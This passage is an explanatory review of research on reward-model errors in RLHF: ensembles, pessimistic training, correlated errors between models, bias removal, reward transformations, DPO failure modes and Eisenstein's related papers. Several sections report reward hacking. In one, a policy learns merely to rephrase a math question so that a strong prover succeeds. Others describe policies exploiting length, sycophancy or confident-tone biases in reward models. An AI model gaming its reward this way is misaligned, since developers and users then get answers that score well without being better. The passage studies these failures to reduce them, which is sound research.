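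All eight experts start from identical weights and are trained on the same preferences, so merging them mainly addresses variance. The gold model was also trained on those preferences, so evaluating with it could miss an error that all eight experts share. The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline, since it ranked only 44.6% of one set of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

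Pessimistic training can reach some shared errors because it does not depend on disagreement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly run best-of-n with the current reward model and lower the scores of the winning answers. Their method, PET, minimizes

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + β · (loss on the preference data).

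The first part lowers the scores of the outputs the reward model currently rates highest. The second, weighted by β, keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. On TL;DR, PET raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

PET can thus lower a score that five ordinary reward models would all have set too high, provided the preference data do not support it. But if raters slightly favored longer summaries, the loss on the preference data keeps the reward model favoring them too. PET can also lower the score of a good answer only because the data contain nothing like it.

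Another response is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrain a small part of it at every step. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow general instructions, by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for answer length.

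The method uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the answer the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. Updating the reward model on these pairs can help it follow a shift in the policy's answers. But if the reward model already overrates long answers, it will label them as winners, and the update may strengthen the error. Human comparisons of the policy's new answers would provide the information that these labels lack.

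### Whether different developers' models err together

Building reward models on different base models would add more variety than changing the random seed. Christian and colleagues traced the contrasting values of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the pretrained models, before any preference training. Reward models that share a base therefore tend to share its leanings, and averaging separately finetuned copies will not remove them. Mixing bases could partly offset them. The differences between bases can persist through preference training. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 preference pairs.

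Evidence from general language models suggests that mixing models from different developers has limits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer. Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

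Panels of language models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models have equal error variance and an average correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts leaves 85% of a single model's error variance. At a correlation of 0.2, it would leave 47%.

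These studies did not test reward models, but in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five from three developers. They found one bias that mixing models might reduce and another that it would not. On math problems, an older reward model favored correct answers padded to about 480 words, while several newer ones penalized the padding, sometimes so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer. These opposite errors could partly cancel in an ensemble.

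The other bias was against expressions of doubt. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer began that way, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of all five would keep this bias because every model shares it.

Fein and colleagues therefore corrected the bias inside each reward model. They compared the model's activations on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction that separated the two, and removed it. This reduced the bias in all five models. The same technique worked for length bias but worked poorly on sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. It corrects a shared error directly, but someone must first identify the bias and build examples of it.

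Correcting one bias can also lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when a reward model relies on several correlated features that are each partly informative about quality. If developers suppress the reward for length, the policy may raise its score through sycophancy or a more confident tone instead.

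## Eisenstein's later work on changing the reward and the training objective

A reward model's mistakes do less damage if a policy gains less by exploiting them. After *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein worked on several papers on changing how training uses the reward model's scores, or what training rewards. Most of these papers had a different lead author.

### A reward with diminishing returns

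Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked what RLHF should maximize if the aim is to produce good answers. Eisenstein is the fourth of seven authors. They call an answer good if raters would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. The ideal policy would then draw from the starting policy's answers but keep only the good ones, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

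starting probability · p(good)^(1/λ).

At λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller λ favors good answers more strongly. RLHF with a reward u leads to a policy proportional to the starting probability times e^(u/λ), so the two policies match if u = log p(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an answer beats the reference is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The reward to maximize is therefore

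u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

When r is well below the reference, u rises by almost one point for every point of r, but when r is well above it, u is nearly flat and never exceeds zero. The table shows how much an improvement multiplies an answer's relative probability at λ = 1. The last row is the paper's own example.

| Chance of beating the reference | Multiplier under the raw reward | Multiplier under the transformed reward |
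|---|---|---|
| 10% → 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 50% → 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 90% → 99% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 99% → 99.9% | 10 | 1.01 |

People would hardly notice the difference between an answer that beats a good reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time, and a reward model probably can't measure that difference reliably. The raw reward still makes the second answer ten times as probable relative to the first.

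The transformation limits how much an answer can gain from a wrong score, but it does not correct the ranking. An overrated answer still scores above a better one, and best-of-n with a single reward model picks the same answer as before. The limit also loosens as the KL penalty weakens. Compared with an answer that matches the reference, an answer can gain at most a factor of 2 at λ = 1, about 1,000 at λ = 0.1, and about a million at λ = 0.05.

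Wang and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of helpfulness data as *Helping or Herding?*, with a 220-million-parameter reward model and a small PaLM 2 policy. They set the reference score for each prompt to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores. They also trained policies for harmlessness, using a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, with either T5-XXL or PaLM 2 as the evaluator.

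It also substantially reduced the list-writing habit and a similar habit in the harmlessness policies, which often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. At about the same KL divergence, the policies wrote fewer answers with very high or very low scores. The formula predicts this, because once an answer scores above the reference, most of the remaining reward comes from improving answers to other prompts.

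Neither half of the formula improved performance on its own. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally and so does not change the ideal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made performance worse, probably because the zero point differs between prompts, so the reward may flatten out too early on one prompt and never on another.

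### Combining rewards for different goals

With this transformation, reward models that measure different qualities can also be combined by adding their transformed rewards. Each transformed reward is the logarithm of a probability, so the sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and answer, that product is the probability that the answer is good in both respects, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

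Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, so RLHF would not favor either. The transformed rewards give the balanced answer a joint probability of 81%, against about 45% for the other, and favor it by a factor of 1.8.

Wang and colleagues compared this sum with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying nine weights. The transformed sum produced more answers that beat the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This was true even in best-of-n and at low KL divergence, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, so the gain there came mainly from balancing the two goals.

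In an ensemble, by contrast, the reward models are all meant to estimate the same quality, so their judgments are far from independent, and the sum is no longer the probability that all of them would approve. Wang and colleagues describe reward-model averaging as complementary to their method but did not test the two together.

### Why direct preference optimization can go wrong

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs directly. DPO rearranges the formula for RLHF's ideal policy to give the reward:

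r(y) = λ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt,

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting policy. A policy thus implies a reward for every answer. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy until preferred answers receive higher rewards than rejected ones.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyzed what happens when each pair of answers has only one label, as is common. Eisenstein is the second author in the published version. If one answer wins the pair's only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of its probability to the other answer's grows, and it reaches its minimum only when the ratio is infinite. The weight λ can slow the ratio's growth, but the minimum is still at an infinite ratio.

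The loss also depends only on the ratio, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. Suppose the starting policy gives each answer in a pair a probability of 1 in 1,000, and training lowers the preferred answer to 1 in 100,000 and the rejected one to 1 in 100 million. At λ = 1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.001, even though the preferred answer is now 100 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may appear nowhere in the training data and may be nonsense.

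Fisch and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple language model that ignores word order. If the two answers in a pair are the same length and differ in more than one word, DPO shifts probability toward strings that repeat whichever word is most overrepresented in the preferred answer. Real language models are far more complex, but other researchers have also seen the probability of preferred answers fall during DPO training.

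### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Their remedy is to bring back an explicit reward model and train the policy to match it. For any two answers to a prompt, the loss is

[ (r(y1) − r(y2)) − λ · log( π(y1)π₀(y2) / (π(y2)π₀(y1)) ) ]².

The first part is the difference in the reward model's scores, and the second is the difference in the rewards implied by the policy. If the reward model puts y1 two points above y2 and λ = 1, the loss is zero when the ratio of y1's probability to y2's is about 7.4 times what it was under the starting policy. A larger ratio raises the loss again, so training no longer pushes the ratio toward infinity.

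Fisch and colleagues proved that minimizing this loss over all possible pairs of answers gives the same policy as RLHF. The method is simpler to run because the reward model can score a fixed set of answers in advance and the policy doesn't have to generate new ones during training. But a policy that matches the reward model perfectly also reproduces its errors.

They therefore extended the method to a set of plausible reward models. The pessimistic aim is to maximize the policy's smallest improvement over the starting policy, as measured across these models. In practice, for each small batch of examples, they train the policy toward the reward model it already matches best and add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

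The paper's theorem linking this procedure to the pessimistic aim needs the set of reward models to contain every weighted average of its members, because the proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum. A set of five separate models does not meet this condition. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start, and one reward model scores the first higher while the other scores the second higher by the same amount. The pessimistic choice is to leave the policy alone, since any change scores worse under one of the models, but the policy given by the theorem is ideal for one of them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

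### Reward models with different length biases

For their main test, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries and treated its scores as the true rewards. They used it to relabel all the pairs and later to evaluate the policies. It scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs where the lengths differed noticeably.

They then chose seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. From each set they drew five smaller samples, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time respectively, and trained a reward model on each sample. The five models therefore differed by design in how much they rewarded length.

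| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Longer summaries won at most 50% of pairs | All methods that matched a reward model beat DPO, and the ensemble generally did best |
| Longer summaries won more than 60% of pairs | Matching a single reward model did best and significantly beat DPO |

The ensemble helped when the length bias in the training data was the opposite of the judge's preference. In those cases, the policy mostly matched the ensemble members whose bias was opposite to that of the data. When the training data favored longer summaries, as the judge did, a single reward model was enough, probably because there was less to correct.

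The gains were small on the Helpfulness data, to which the researchers added no bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat the starting policy on 65.8% of prompts, compared with 64.2% for DPO and 65.6% for a single reward model. In a direct comparison with DPO, the ensemble method won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while the single-model method won and lost equally often.

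Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of checkpoints, copies of one reward model saved at different points in training, but it gave no gain. In these experiments, diversity helped only when the researchers designed it, which they could do because they already knew which bias to vary. They did not report testing separately pretrained reward models, which could add some variety without that knowledge.

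### Training for best-of-n

Eisenstein is also the fourth of twelve authors on *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a method for training policies whose answers will later go through best-of-n. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues noted that ordinary RLHF improves a single typical answer instead of the best of several. They first replace each answer's score with a percentile u, the share of 100 answers from the starting policy that it beats. For best-of-4 they then use e^(10u) as the reward, so moving from the 90th to the 100th percentile raises the reward about 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. With rewards of this kind, the policies' best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization than with the best existing methods.

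For harmlessness, they instead rewarded improvements in the worst answers, because an attacker can ask the same harmful question many times and use whichever answer is most dangerous. Win rates for the worst of several answers rose by up to 5%.

The researchers also report that converting scores to percentiles reduces reward hacking. Percentiles cap the reward, much as the log-sigmoid does, but they too keep the reward model's ranking. The steep reward for best-of-4 could weaken this protection, because it is largest at the very top of the ranking, where an overrated answer would also appear.

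### Rewarding progress instead of final answers

In math, a program can check the final answer, which avoids many of the errors of a learned preference model. But checking only the final answer doesn't show which steps of a long solution helped. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), on which Eisenstein is fifth of nine authors, therefore proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer. To estimate that chance, another model, the "prover", tries to finish the solution from before and after the step.

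A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so neither is good at distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues found a clear case of reward hacking when they rewarded the policy for the strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

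In "Rewarding Progress," Eisenstein and his coauthors trained verifiers to predict each step's progress toward a correct answer, and added those predictions to the reward for a correct final answer. Search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than search that scored only complete solutions, and reinforcement learning needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. A prover (the model used to measure progress) with 2 billion parameters worked best even for training a policy with 9 billion, so the prover need not be stronger than the policy.

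### Learning when to express doubt

Eisenstein was the lead author of a paper on teaching models to recognize what they know. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, had three copies of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters, answer factual questions together. One copy receives the question but has no search tool. It asks the other two, which can search Wikipedia or a database of medical abstracts, and each replies with either a confident answer or a hedged one. The group's reward is

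accuracy of the final answer − δ · number of searches,

where δ is the cost of a search. Nothing rewards hedging directly. An agent that confidently gives a wrong answer can mislead the one that asked, which lowers the reward for all of them. This gives expressions of doubt a value that the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues failed to recognize.

The researchers used game theory to work out when this should succeed. Suppose one helper is right 80% of the time after searching and the other 40%, either is right 30% of the time by guessing, and searching reduces a helper's payoff by 0.15. The only stable outcome is for the helper with the better search tool to search and answer confidently while the other guesses and hedges. If the second helper also searched, the asker would get two confident answers and might choose the worse one. If both tools worked equally well, there could be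 two stable outcomes, and confidence would no longer indicate a better tool.

The researchers repeatedly sampled these conversations and finetuned the model on the successful ones. To keep the model from learning from lucky guesses, they first chose the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and then the best conversation that followed that sequence. The trained model became much better at judging when to search and expressed its uncertainty more accurately. Both improvements carried over to a single model working alone, including on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

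### Evaluation with noisy judges

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, showed how to combine many cheap automated ratings with a few human ones. The cheap judge rates every answer, and a human rates each answer with probability p. The estimate is the average of

cheap rating + (human rating − cheap rating) / p,

where the second term counts only for answers that a human rated. Dividing by p makes up for the answers that humans skipped, so on average the estimate equals the mean human rating, even if the cheap judge is badly biased.

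A poor judge still makes the estimate noisier. The researchers derived the value of p that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget. If a human rating costs 100 times as much as an automated one, their formulas give these results:

| Cheap judge's mean squared error, as a share of the variance in human ratings | Share of answers humans should rate | Squared error of the estimate, compared with spending the whole budget on human ratings |
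|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 10% | 61% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% |

If the judge's error is about as large as the variance in human ratings, it is best to leave the judge out. A refined version of the method sends answers to humans more often when the judge is likely to be wrong, and always uses a human rating when the judge's uncertainty is above a certain level. This helps most when some examples are much harder to judge than others, but it requires a good estimate of the judge's uncertainty, which is hard to get before any human ratings exist.

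The method gives an unbiased average score for a policy, but it does not make the judge itself more accurate, so a policy trained against the judge's ratings could still learn to exploit them. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), on which Eisenstein is fifth of seven authors, extends the underlying statistical method to several sources of predictions.
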